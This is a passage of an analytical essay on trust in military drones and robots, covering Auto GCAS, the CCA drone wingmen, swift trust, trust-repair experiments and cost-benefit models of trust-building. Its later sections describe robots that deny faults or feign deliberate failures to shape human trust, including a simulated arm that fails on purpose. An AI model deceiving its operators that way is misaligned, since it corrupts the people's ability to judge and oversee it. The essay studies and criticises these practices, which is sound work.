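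The trust seems largely deserved. Hobbs and Li credit Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s by 2023. The remaining danger is that pilots will fly lower or more aggressively because they expect the system to rescue them. Lyons and colleagues warned of this in 2015, and thought the chevrons might encourage such flying by showing pilots how close to the ground they could get.

The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of ground collision that had happened in the past. If the system prevented 98 percent, pilots would have to get into such danger 50 times as often for the number of crashes to return to its old level. But the 98 percent figure comes from accidents among pilots who had no such system, so it may not hold for a pilot who dives at a ridge on purpose.

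### Drone wingmen in 2026

Auto GCAS performs one manoeuvre in one kind of emergency, but the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters, may have to do many different things. The first two designs are the YFQ-42A, built by General Atomics, and the YFQ-44A, built by Anduril.

In July 2026, the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile. Both designs flew beside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters did not control them. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported plans to use the drones in an exercise called Emerald Flag to test how they work with crewed aircraft.

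In early October, an F-22 pilot in flight gave high-level tactical instructions to one YFQ-44A drone, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). By December, four CCAs were taking part in their largest evaluations to date, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

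The October flight showed that a fighter pilot can direct a drone from the air. It did not measure trust, since a pilot may follow the whole test plan while doubting the drone. It was also weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails on half its flights has an even chance of passing a single demonstration.

In larger evaluations, the Air Force could measure trust by asking pilots before each flight what they expect the drone to do and recording which tasks they refuse to hand over. Comparing their answers and refusals with how the drone performed would show whether the pilots trusted it too much or too little.

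### The case for simulation

Frank Kendall, who made drone wingmen a priority as Air Force secretary under President Biden, wants pilots to get most of their early experience in simulators, mainly because simulators allow far more trials than flying does. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said in a discussion that Defense News (2026) reported in July. Pilots in linked cockpits fight a battle together, with their sensors showing simulated enemies and friends. According to Kendall, teams with drone wingmen are beating teams without them and losing no crewed fighters. The simulations then help to decide what the live exercises should cover.

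Those victories show that the drones could be valuable, but the results depend on how well the simulation represents the enemy. Kendall expects China to field similar aircraft, and says that intelligence about their tactics and weaknesses will be hard to get. A pilot who wins many simulated battles against the wrong tactics may trust the drones too much in a real one.

Fast development can also make what pilots have learned about a system out of date. Kendall recalled flying in an F-16 modified with AI. Its testers collected data during the day, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software and flew again the next day. This is a good way to improve the system, but before each flight the pilot needs to know which of the previous day's lessons still apply.

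Kendall also worries that the Air Force will use early setbacks in exercises as an excuse to "retreat", but pilots' enthusiasm encourages him. When he asked a crew developing CCA tactics why there was so little resistance, a young fighter pilot replied, "Sir, these things are going to save our lives." F-16 pilots' belief in the benefits of Auto GCAS also helped them trust it, but they could point to actual saves. Until CCAs have a comparable record, the Air Force should examine pilots' enthusiasm for them as carefully as it would examine resistance.

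Whether a setback justifies giving the system fewer tasks depends on what failed. If a drone loses its link and flies home as planned, pilots have learned something useful about its integrity. But if it loses its link and continues an attack the pilot had cancelled, the Air Force should take that task away until engineers have found the cause. Deciding before the exercise how to respond to each kind of failure would make it harder to explain away a bad result or abandon the whole programme over a minor one.

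### Doctrine and permissions

Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting airmen comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Doctrine would cover when an F-22 pilot should send a drone ahead and what to do if it stops responding. Permissions would set out which decisions the drone may make alone. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said after the October flight that the service must "test often, learn fast".

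A panel speaker quoted in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* said the pilot of a crewed aircraft must be able to count on the drones to carry out requests. That standard covers ability and part of integrity, but not what a drone does when nobody has asked it to do anything, such as whether it protects the crewed aircraft or continues its attack when it cannot do both. Permissions have to cover those cases, and pilots have to practise them.

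The Air Force could expand what a drone is permitted to do one task at a time. The drone might begin by flying in formation, then search an area, then propose targets. Permission for each task would depend on the drone's record in that task, because flying well in formation is poor evidence that it can tell a decoy from a radar. Pilots could also practise calling the drone off an attack on every training flight, much as F-16 pilots used PARS, so that they know how quickly it responds.

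Pilots can influence such rules more easily if they join early. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) describes recommendations by Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, who wanted operators involved from the start of development and protected from an overwhelming workload. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* reports that the Air Force has since created an Experimental Operations Unit, where operators work beside developers. The unit aims to work out how to use the drones in as little as two or three years, instead of the usual 10 to 15. Operators who help shape a drone will know its faults unusually well, as the Auto GCAS test pilots did, so the Air Force still needs to test its training on pilots who arrive later.

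### Swift trust

Sometimes there is no time for a careful introduction, as when a squad receives a replacement vehicle halfway through an operation or a pilot has to direct another unit's drone. The operators have to rely on swift trust, judging the machine provisionally by its category, unit or certificate. Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer developed the idea in 1996 to explain how temporary groups of people, such as film crews, can work together before they know one another.

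Swift trust often works between people because a certificate is evidence of shared training. A pilot who meets an unfamiliar wingman knows that the wingman has passed similar courses, uses the same radio calls and will probably react to an attack the same way. A robot's new teammates may learn much less from its certificate.

Suppose the army certifies any resupply vehicle that finds at least 90 percent of 200 practice mines, and testers bury 190 of them in sand and 10 in clay. A vehicle that detects 95 percent of mines in sand and 60 percent in clay will find about 187 on average, or 93 percent, and will usually pass. A squad operating on clay soil may then receive a certified vehicle that misses four in ten mines there. Although the certificate accurately reports the test result, it will lead the squad to overtrust the vehicle from the first patrol.

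The lack of shared training can also make the vehicle seem worse than it is. Soldiers who have drilled together stop when their leader raises a fist. If nobody has programmed the new vehicle to recognise the signal, it will drive on, and the squad may conclude that it ignores orders.

Reputation can be a reasonable basis for a first judgement. Lyons (2015) lists reputation, institutional norms and perceived benefits among the influences on initial trust, and notes that different factors may sustain trust later. The Auto GCAS test pilots had good grounds for their early trust because they knew the engineers, but a squad that knows only the manufacturer's name has much weaker grounds. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute is stricter, arguing that trust in an AI wingman "does not come prepackaged in the hardware" and grows through repeated interaction.

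Trust based on category could mislead pilots who work with the two CCA designs. A pilot who has learned when to rely on a YFQ-44A may expect a YFQ-42A to behave the same way, although another company builds it. Some of Shaw's students made a similar mistake when they trusted a faulty drone about as much as the others, but experienced pilots may be more discriminating. In a study described by PsyPost, one unreliable drone did not lower fighter pilots' trust in the others, though Lyons, who worked on the study, said the result needed replication.

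A unit that hands over a robot can reduce the danger by providing one page that lists the robot's software version, test conditions and known failures, and explains how to stop it. The new squad should then spend half an hour giving the robot basic orders, including the order to stop, and watching it search for a few practice mines in the local soil. If there is no time even for that, the robot can carry supplies at the back while a person with a detector goes in front.

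## Responding when the machine fails

Even after a careful introduction, a resupply vehicle will sometimes lead a squad onto a mine. The soldiers will probably trust it less, and their commander will have to decide whether to rebuild that trust. Trust repair is anything people or machines say or do to rebuild trust, such as apologizing, explaining what happened or fitting a new sensor. The right response depends on why the vehicle led the squad onto the mine.

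### Finding the cause

The vehicle's stored record can help to separate four causes that look the same to soldiers on the track:

| What the record shows | Cause | Remedy | When trust should return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor missed a mine in sand, as it does 5 percent of the time | A known limit of its ability | Remind soldiers of the miss rate | It should hardly have fallen |
| The sensor has started missing mines of a kind it used to find | A new fault in its ability | Repair the sensor | After new tests |
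| The vehicle was late and skipped a required halt | A broken rule | Make the software enforce the rule | When logs show that it halts even when late |
| The planner estimated the risk correctly and took the faster road | A priority that the squad does not share | Change the safety weight *w*, or justify it to the squad | Only if the squad accepts the weight |

A leader who thought that the sensor never missed should not return to that belief, even after a good apology. If the sensor has a new fault, low trust protects the squad until engineers repair it. A disagreement over priorities may have no technical remedy. If the commander decides that the mission justifies the faster road, the soldiers will be right to think that the vehicle gives their safety less weight than they would.

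### An error or a choice

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared how people react when a partner exposes them to the same danger by mistake and by choice. The Dutch Ministry of Defence funded the work. Forty-four students, nearly all Dutch and aged 22.6 on average, each carried out two reconnaissance missions in a computer simulation. A partner that could detect explosives led the way. Half the students followed a virtual soldier and half followed a virtual four-legged robot. An experimenter in the next room steered both, but students with the robot believed it was acting by itself.

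Partway through each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. In one mission, the partner then admitted that it had advised the student badly and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it explained that it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. In both missions, it also acknowledged that the student had been in danger.

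Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity after an early success, after the explosion and after the explanation, using an 11-item questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5.

| Judgement | Explanation | After early success | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
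| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The error explanation raised all three ratings, although the ability rating regained less than 40 percent of what it had lost. After the choice explanation, the ability rating recovered slightly, integrity hardly moved and benevolence fell further. Partial eta squared measures the share of variation that an effect accounts for after setting aside the other effects. It was 0.668 for the change in ratings over time, 0.173 for the difference in how the two explanations changed the three ratings, and 0.001 for the difference between human and robot partners.

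That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With 22 students in each group, a gap between human and robot would be statistically significant only if it reached about 0.6 standard deviations. Both partners were also on-screen characters, and students rated the human soldier only slightly more human-like than the robot (2.7 against 2.2 out of 5).

The experiment also leaves some doubt about the effect of the explanations, because every mission included one and perceived ability might have recovered somewhat without it. The error explanation also contained an admission of failure, which Kox and colleagues think may have worked as an apology. Some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

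It was reasonable for the students to rate their partner's benevolence lower after the choice explanation, because they had learned that it would risk their safety to save time. The partner was not selfish, unlike the runner in the 2022 money game that collected boxes for itself, but the students had not agreed to its reason, even though that reason was defensible. Kox and colleagues suspect that people would react less strongly if they knew a partner's priorities beforehand, and that soldiers, whose training may put the mission first, would be more forgiving than students. No one has yet tested either idea in this simulation.

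If people forgive errors more readily than choices, as these results suggest, manufacturers have an incentive to protect their reputations by describing choices as errors.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes four common ways to repair trust verbally and how researchers think they work. An apology expresses regret and encourages people to forgive. A denial rejects the blame and works by misinforming people. An explanation gives reasons and works by informing them. A promise turns attention to future behaviour and encourages people to forget. Only the explanation is meant to make an operator's judgement more accurate, and it does so only if it is true.

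In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati show how much a machine's wording can matter when its behaviour stays the same. They had 82 people from Yale University and the surrounding town, with an average age of 21, play a shooting game against a small humanoid robot. The robot promised not to use a power-up that froze the player's spaceship for 15 seconds, then used it in the third of ten rounds. It either said it had hit the wrong button, which made the broken promise look like incompetence, or cheered, which made it look deliberate. After the round it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

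In the next round, players could freeze the robot in return, although another power-up usually earned them more points. The share who took revenge varied widely:

| How the robot presented the broken promise | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| As a mistake | 14% | 29% |
| As deliberate | 30% | 60% |

After the game, players rated their trust in the robot on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot that apologised for a mistake scored 3.54, the one that denied a mistake 2.73, and the one that apologised for a deliberate act 2.88. Denying a deliberate act brought slightly more trust than apologising for it, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is odd, because the same denial provoked the most revenge. Sebo and colleagues suggest that players took revenge in the heat of the moment and answered the questionnaire more calmly. The gap in revenge between "mistaken"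 and "deliberate" robots had also disappeared by the players' second chance to retaliate.

All four robots did the same thing, which is worrying for a military user. When a robot apologized, calling the act an accident won it more trust but did not make it any more likely to keep its word. Sebo and colleagues advise caution about such designs, and point to research on people in which a denial that turned out to be a lie reduced trust more than an apology would have. An armed force that keeps its machines' logs should expect to discover such lies.

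Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people (240, according to Innovation Toronto) work with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot fetched boxes and the person checked their serial numbers. Each wrong box lost the team time and points. After three wrong boxes and three attempts at repair, none of the four methods tested (apologies, explanations, promises and denials) had fully restored the robot's perceived ability or integrity. Denials did worst, and the other three did about equally well.

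Esterwood notes that participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, so the experiment cannot show whether the first repair worked temporarily. A full recovery would have been a bad sign anyway, because the robot had just made its third mistake. In a related experiment, repairs significantly affected trust only after the second of three violations.

Later studies have not produced a clear ranking of repair methods. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies in 2025 and found that repair has an effect overall, though Hindi (2025), reporting on the work for their university, adds that apologies do not always help. Denial is the most disputed method. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (*Would You Trust Me Now?*) found in a laboratory study that denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, whether the robot had been incompetent or dishonest. But Romeo, Torre and colleagues (*The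 Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*) found that denials, promises and justifications could all repair trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite mixed results for promises. In one experiment, a promise restored more trust than an explanation, but in another, a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

### Recovery takes time

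An explanation may need time to work. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate, 14 in person and 24 online. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help because it was evacuating a bystander, which the players could not see. Half the players got the message "I'm busy," while the other half were told that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot came back after 30 seconds in both cases.

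Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game:

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to soften the first drop in trust, but by the end people who had received it trusted the robot almost as much as before, and significantly more than the others did (p = 0.026). Schaefer's scale, a longer questionnaire, gives weaker evidence, because scores fell almost as much with the explanation (5.8 points) as without it (6.4 points). Webb and colleagues stress that only the fall without the explanation was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two falls differed. "I'm busy" is also a rather rude message, so part of the benefit may have come from politeness.

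The result seems to conflict with Kox and colleagues' finding, since in both experiments a partner put something else ahead of the participant and admitted it, but the reasons differed. Most people would accept that a bystander's life comes before their own request for help, while fewer would accept being put in danger to save time. The firefighters also saw the robot return and put out more fires with them, whereas Kox's students gave their last rating soon after the explanation. An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing only the robot's reason in the firefighting game.

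Participants in these experiments risked only a harmless bang, the loss of a few points or a 30-second wait, and none of the experiments set out to recruit soldiers. Kox's students also had to follow their partner, so nobody knows whether those who thought it less benevolent would have refused to follow it. Words probably restore less trust after a real injury. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, by Nicola Webb and Edmund Hunt, cites a review in which explanations were less effective after severe violations. It also includes the comment "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust" from a participant in an earlier trial whose robots stopped responding during a simulated gas leak.

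### Keeping trust sufficient for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026) propose that a team should aim to have enough trust for its present task rather than to restore lost trust. They call this "satisficing", which means settling for what is good enough. The threshold for enough trust can rise even when the robot has done nothing wrong, so waiting for a failure before repairing trust is too late.

Their process starts before the mission, when the team agrees which tasks the robot may do alone and what will trigger a change. During the mission, a computer model estimates people's trust from signs such as how often they take over from the robot. Another possible sign is how closely a person and a robot move in step, which correlated with changes in trust in a trial with 22 people and two wheeled robots. The model compares its estimate with the trust that the next task requires. After the mission,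 the team uses the logs to simulate what would have happened if it had responded differently.

If a team's trust in a robot does not match the trust a task requires, the team can raise trust, lower it by warning people about the robot's limits, or reduce the trust needed by giving a human more control. Webb and Hunt consider the last option essential for moral decisions, such as whether to keep watching a building or help a civilian leave it. They think a robot should hand such decisions to a person, however much its team trusts it.

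"Sufficient" trust could still be too much. If a task needs a lot of trust and the robot deserves little, a system that compares only the operator's trust with the task's demands will try to persuade the operator to trust a bad machine. Like Hou's control loop, it therefore also needs an estimate of what the machine deserves:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The machine is good enough for the task, but the operator trusts it too little | Raise trust by showing evidence from similar conditions |
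| The operator trusts the machine more than it deserves | Lower trust by stating the limit |
| The task needs more trust than the machine deserves | Give a human more control, or give the machine another task |

The framework is an outline, and Webb and Hunt say that its trust measures need more research.

### A search robot in the dust

Suppose a robot searches a building for tripwires ahead of a squad. One room in ten has a wire, and the robot finds 95 percent of them without false alarms. When it reports that a room is clear, the chance that it has missed a wire there is

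(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.6 percent.

The commander will accept up to 1 percent, so soldiers may enter on the robot's word alone.

Dust then settles on the robot's camera, and its detection rate falls to 60 percent. The chance of a wire in a "clear" room rises to 4.3 percent, or about one room in 24. The robot does not detect the problem. After seeing 40 rooms go well, the operator sends soldiers in as soon as each report arrives. A system that tracked only the operator's trust would not detect a problem either, because trust is high, as the task requires.

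The commander has ordered an hourly check with ten practice wires, and this robot misses four. A robot with a clean camera would miss three or more only about 1 percent of the time, while one that finds 60 percent of wires would do so 83 percent of the time.

The operator first needs to trust the robot less, so the commander tells the whole squad that the robot may be missing four wires in ten. So that the squad can continue, the operator starts to study the video of each doorway before anyone enters, and spots 80 percent of the wires that the robot misses. This lowers the risk to 0.9 percent, just within the limit. If each check takes two minutes, the next 30 rooms will take an extra hour.

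At the next halt a soldier cleans the camera, and the robot finds all ten practice wires. It would be very unlikely to do this if it still found only 60 percent. But a robot that finds 90 percent would pass about one time in three, and would leave a risk of 1.1 percent. The operator should therefore keep checking doorways until the robot has passed a longer test.

If the machine passes that test back at base but the operator still studies every doorway on the next mission, the problem is now undertrust. It keeps the squad in a dangerous building for an extra hour. This is the time to raise the operator's trust by going through the test results with them.

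### Repairing trust without repairing the machine

The main objection to verbal trust repair is that if it works and the machine stays the same, operators will trust the machine more than they should. An apology from the robot, for example, would not have cleaned its camera. Several of the experiments show signs of this problem. Kox's students rated their partner's ability higher after hearing that its sensor was too weak, although it was still using that sensor to lead them through an area with explosives.

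Apologies had a similar effect in the construction-robot experiment, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. The robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The 30 participants regained 44 percent of their lost trust after a failed delivery and 38 percent after a wrong report. Warmth ratings recovered most, but competence ratings also rose, before the robot had shown any improvement. The experiment had no group without an apology, so some of this recovery may have been due to the passage of time.

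In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, the robot sometimes said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and left any correction to the participant. At other times it named its mistake and, if it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, corrected it. Participants trusted the robot more after either response than when it ignored the failure. Trust did not differ significantly between the two responses, but with 54 participants the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

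A reasonable reply to the objection is that a robot that admits a mistake may be showing that it can detect its own failures, and so could warn soldiers in time. But that justifies more trust in its warnings, not in its sensor. The researchers in these experiments also scripted the admissions, so the robots had not detected anything.

Soldiers need to hear about a repair, or they may keep avoiding a machine that now works. The message should include something they can check. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one robot responded to a wrong delivery by promising not to repeat the mistake, while another reported that a smudge had confused its cameras and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. People can check the second message by looking at the lens. Esterwood likewise advises that a robot should master a new task before it tries to win back trust, or it may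 lose that trust for good, according to the University of Michigan.

For the resupply vehicle, a commander could respond to a mine strike in this order:

1. Limit use. The vehicle stops leading at once and carries supplies behind a soldier with a detector. The commander withdraws only the functions that may have failed, because a complete ban can create new dangers, as it did when the Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing.

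2. Find the cause. Engineers secure the logs before anyone restarts the software. They check the sensor, the halts and the route choice separately, since more than one may have failed. They also ask what the soldiers expected the vehicle to do, in case the briefing was wrong.

3. Fix it. This may mean a new sensor, a rule that the software cannot skip or a different value of *w*. If the commander keeps the old value, the squad hears the reason before its next patrol.

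4. Show the fix. The squad watches the vehicle search for practice mines in the soil where it failed. If it must find more than 90 percent in sand, 29 finds in a row would give 95 percent confidence that it does. But a healthy vehicle, which finds 95 percent, would manage such a run less than a quarter of the time. A fairer test uses 200 mines and allows up to 12 misses. A healthy vehicle would pass it about four times in five, and one that finds only 90 percent would pass about 3 percent of the time.

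5. Restore authority. The vehicle leads again in sand first, and in clay only after a separate test there. Before the first patrol, the commander asks each leader how many of the next 20 mines it will find. A leader who answers 20 has too much faith in the repair, and one who answers 10 needs to see the test results again.

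## Deciding what trust-building is worth its cost

Burying 200 practice mines to show a squad that its vehicle works again takes soldiers away from other work, so the commander has to ask how the test will change what the squad does. Greater trust is useful only if it leads the squad to rely on the vehicle where it finds more mines than the soldiers would, and it does harm if the squad also relies on the vehicle where it finds fewer.

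### What trust-building costs

Testing takes time and money, but testing too little can do more harm. According to Razin and Alexander, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq the Army had tested Patriot against aircraft with a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. Friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the invasion, many with features the tests had lacked. Suppose a dangerous confusion arises once in 5,000 flights. Five hundred trials would have about a one in ten chance of revealing it, while 20,000 sorties would produce it about four times.

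Explanations take up operators' attention, and Razin and Alexander warn that too much explanation can overload operators until they rely on the machine because they have no capacity for anything else. This would appear in a log as greater reliance, so designers might conclude that the explanations had worked.

An enemy can also locate a drone by its radio messages, or jam them. A drone that sends a two-second status report every 30 seconds transmits for four minutes an hour. If it reports only when its plan changes, say six times an hour, it transmits for 12 seconds. But the pilot then cannot tell whether silence means that the plan has not changed or that the enemy has jammed the link, so the crew needs to agree beforehand what to do if the drone stays silent.

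Cautious behaviour may reassure soldiers but still put them in danger. If a resupply vehicle halts at every culvert, the squad behind it spends longer in the open. Designers can also choose less caution, as those of the F-16's ground-collision system did when they accepted late activation to avoid annoying pilots.

The last drawback of trust-building is overtrust, which vendors have little reason to take into account because they gain from maximising trust. Razin and Alexander make this point using Tesla, which the public trusted more than any other company in early 2022 to develop safe self-driving cars. They think overtrust probably led to more than 700 crashes. That figure is hard to interpret, because a count of crashes does not separate overtrust from other causes. But the vendors' conflict of interest is still a good reason for an army to do its own tests.

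Not building trust also takes resources, because people have to do work the system could do. Balis and O'Neill (2022) report in *Trust in AI* that NASA made little use of its early Mars rovers' autonomy because it feared the consequences of a failure, and instead had large teams of engineers manage the rovers in detail.

### Better, better understood or better liked

An army could spend money on a drone antenna that resists jamming, a light that comes on when jamming begins, or a friendlier voice. All three might raise the same trust score, but the antenna improves the drone and the light helps the operator understand it, while the voice only makes the operator like it more.

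A robot can gain a lot of trust through charm. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students take turns with a robot dog to search a yard for cubes that helped them decipher a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which found useful cubes in some versions and made frequent mistakes in others. The dog also either kept its distance or acted attentively, following the student around, dancing when they found a useful cube and hanging its head when they did not. Students trusted an attentive dog that searched badly about as much as a competent one. When the dog kept its distance, poor searching substantially reduced their trust. The questions were about trust in the dog's competence, so its attentiveness had improved students' opinion of its ability even though they could see it searching badly.

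Entertaining behaviour can also reduce some kinds of trust. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot either handed an object over normally or playfully tricked the person first. People enjoyed the trick more and rated the robot slightly more competent, but less reliable, ethical and benevolent. A survey of only how much people liked working with the robot would not have shown these lower ratings.

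Some trust-building measures are harder to classify. Balis and O'Neill report that parachute regiments lost confidence when the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes. The army restored their confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute packed by the machine. One safe landing provides almost no evidence about a failure rate of one in 10,000. But a supervisor who expects to jump has a strong reason to maintain the machine, so the rule may also have made the parachutes safer.

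Tate describes a weaker gesture by American Airlines. When it brought the Boeing 737 MAX back into service, the airline publicised that its president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate considers this irrelevant to regulators, although it might reassure the public. Everybody knew about that one flight in advance, so the airline could take special care with it, whereas the parachute supervisor could not know which parachute to pack with special care.

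Briefings can fall into either category. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* recommends "trust priming", which means shaping how people see a robot before a mission. It cites an experiment in which information about a chatbot changed how trustworthy, empathetic and capable it seemed to people. A briefing that gives the robot's real failure rate improves soldiers' understanding of it, but one that describes the robot as a loyal dog may lead them to expect loyalty, which the robot doesn't have.

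### When more reliance makes a team worse

Suppose a unit has software that combines images from several drones and labels vehicles as military or civilian. Its labels are right 92 percent of the time normally, and 60 percent when an enemy jams the links between the drones. An operator working alone from one camera is right 80 percent of the time in both conditions. Suppose also that, within each condition, operators are as likely to rely on the software for hard cases as for easy ones. If they rely on it in a share *p* of cases and its accuracy is *m*, the team's accuracy is

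*pm* + (1 − *p*) × 0.8.

Operators now accept half of the labels. The army is considering a campaign that would raise this to 90 percent:

| How operators use the software | Accuracy normally | Accuracy under jamming | Overall, with jamming in 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on it in 50% of cases everywhere | 86.0% | 70.0% | 79.6% |
| Rely on it in 90% of cases everywhere | 90.8% | 62.0% | 79.3% |
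| Rely on it in 90% normally and 10% under jamming | 90.8% | 78.0% | 85.7% |
| Switch it off | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The campaign adds 4.8 points in normal conditions and subtracts 8 under jamming. If *j* is the share of cases with jamming, the gain and loss are equal when 4.8(1 − *j*) = 8*j*, which gives *j* = 0.375. Above that share, the campaign harms the team. At 40 percent jamming, the unit would do better to switch the software off than to use it at either fixed level. An army that compared only the results before and after its campaign would miss this option.

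Changing reliance with the conditions does much better, but operators then have to check for jamming. Suppose the check takes 10 seconds per case. Vehicles may drive out of sight in that time, so suppose each second does as much harm as 0.2 wrong labels per 100 cases. The delay then lowers the score by 2 points, to a net 83.7 percent. Without that deduction, changing reliance scores 5.7 points higher than switching the software off, so the two options would score the same if the check took about 28 seconds.

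The check is less useful if jamming is rare. Compared with relying on the software in 90 percent of cases, jammed or not, it improves accuracy by 16 points, but only in cases with jamming. If the check also brings a 2-point loss across all cases, it is worthwhile only when jamming affects more than 12.5 percent of them. If jamming affects more than about 69 percent, the unit would do better to switch the software off and skip the check.

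The army can now compare its spending options. Suppose that a better antenna would raise the software's accuracy under jamming from 60 to 75 percent, and that a friendly voice would make operators rely on it in 90 percent of cases everywhere. With jamming in 40 percent of cases, the scores after the cost of any delay are:

| Purchase | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.6 |
| Friendly voice | 79.3 |
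| Antenna | 82.6 |
| Jamming check | 83.7 |
| Antenna and jamming check | 84.3 |
| Antenna and friendly voice | 84.7 |

The voice does harm without the antenna but adds 2.1 points with it, because the software is then right more often than the operators on average. Spending on likeability can therefore be worthwhile when people are avoiding a good machine. Showing operators the antenna's test results might raise their reliance just as much. A friendly voice would sound the same whatever the results, but operators who see the results could rely on the software less if later ones were worse.

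The benefits of the other purchases overlap. The antenna adds 3 points by itself but only 0.6 if the unit already has the check, so the army should not add up the gains that separate suppliers promise.

Real operators may do better than these figures if they can recognise the cases that the software gets wrong. If so, relying on it half the time could beat both extremes. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a mistake that leads to an attack on civilians is worse than one that doesn't.

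### Robots that plan around trust

Some researchers want the robot to manage how much people rely on it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot arm clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reached for an object, a person could let it continue or step in. The team scored 1 point for each bottle the robot moved, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. They lost 4 points if it dropped the can and 9 if it dropped the glass, but none if it dropped a bottle. If the person stepped in, the team scored zero.

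The robot used a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part was the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot planned in four steps:

1. It kept a probability for each level of trust.
2. It predicted how likely the person was to let it take each object at each level.
3. It predicted how a success, a failure or an intervention would change the person's trust.
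4. It chose the action with the best expected total over the whole task, then revised its probabilities after seeing what the person did.

For step 2, the model assumes that someone who thinks the robot will succeed with probability *b* expects *v* = *br* + (1 − *b*)*f* points from letting it continue, where *r* is the score for success and *f* the score for failure. The chance that they let it continue is 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). For someone with the same belief *b* about every object, this gives:

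| Object | Chance of letting the robot continue if *b* = 0.5 | If *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 62% | 71% |
| Can | 27% | 80% |
| Glass | 5% | 86% |

A person who doubts the robot will probably let it take a bottle but not the glass. The robot therefore started with the bottles, built trust and took the glass last. A comparison robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth the most.

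Chen and colleagues tested both robots with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments. Online, people stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass. In the laboratory, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71 percent less often for the glass.

However, the way average trust developed did not differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-aware robot did better because it attempted the glass after people had begun to trust it. It is also unclear how much the hidden trust level improves the model. When Chen and colleagues fitted the model to earlier participants' choices, it did only slightly better than a version without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though it had more parameters.

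The robot in these experiments never dropped anything, so people were right to let it take the glass. But moving a bottle is weak evidence that a robot can handle glass. A supplier could use the same order of tasks to win trust for a robot that breaks most glasses it picks up.

Chen and colleagues next simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90 percent of the time and could also fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. This plan averaged −1.36 points across 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. They did not test the plan on people.

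The arm's plan to fail deliberately has a good aim, lowering trust that is too high, but it deceives the person. Chen and colleagues explain that the arm failed deliberately because it could not talk. A warning light on the glass would protect it without wasting the bottles. If soldiers discovered that a vehicle had been faking errors, they could no longer learn anything from its real ones.

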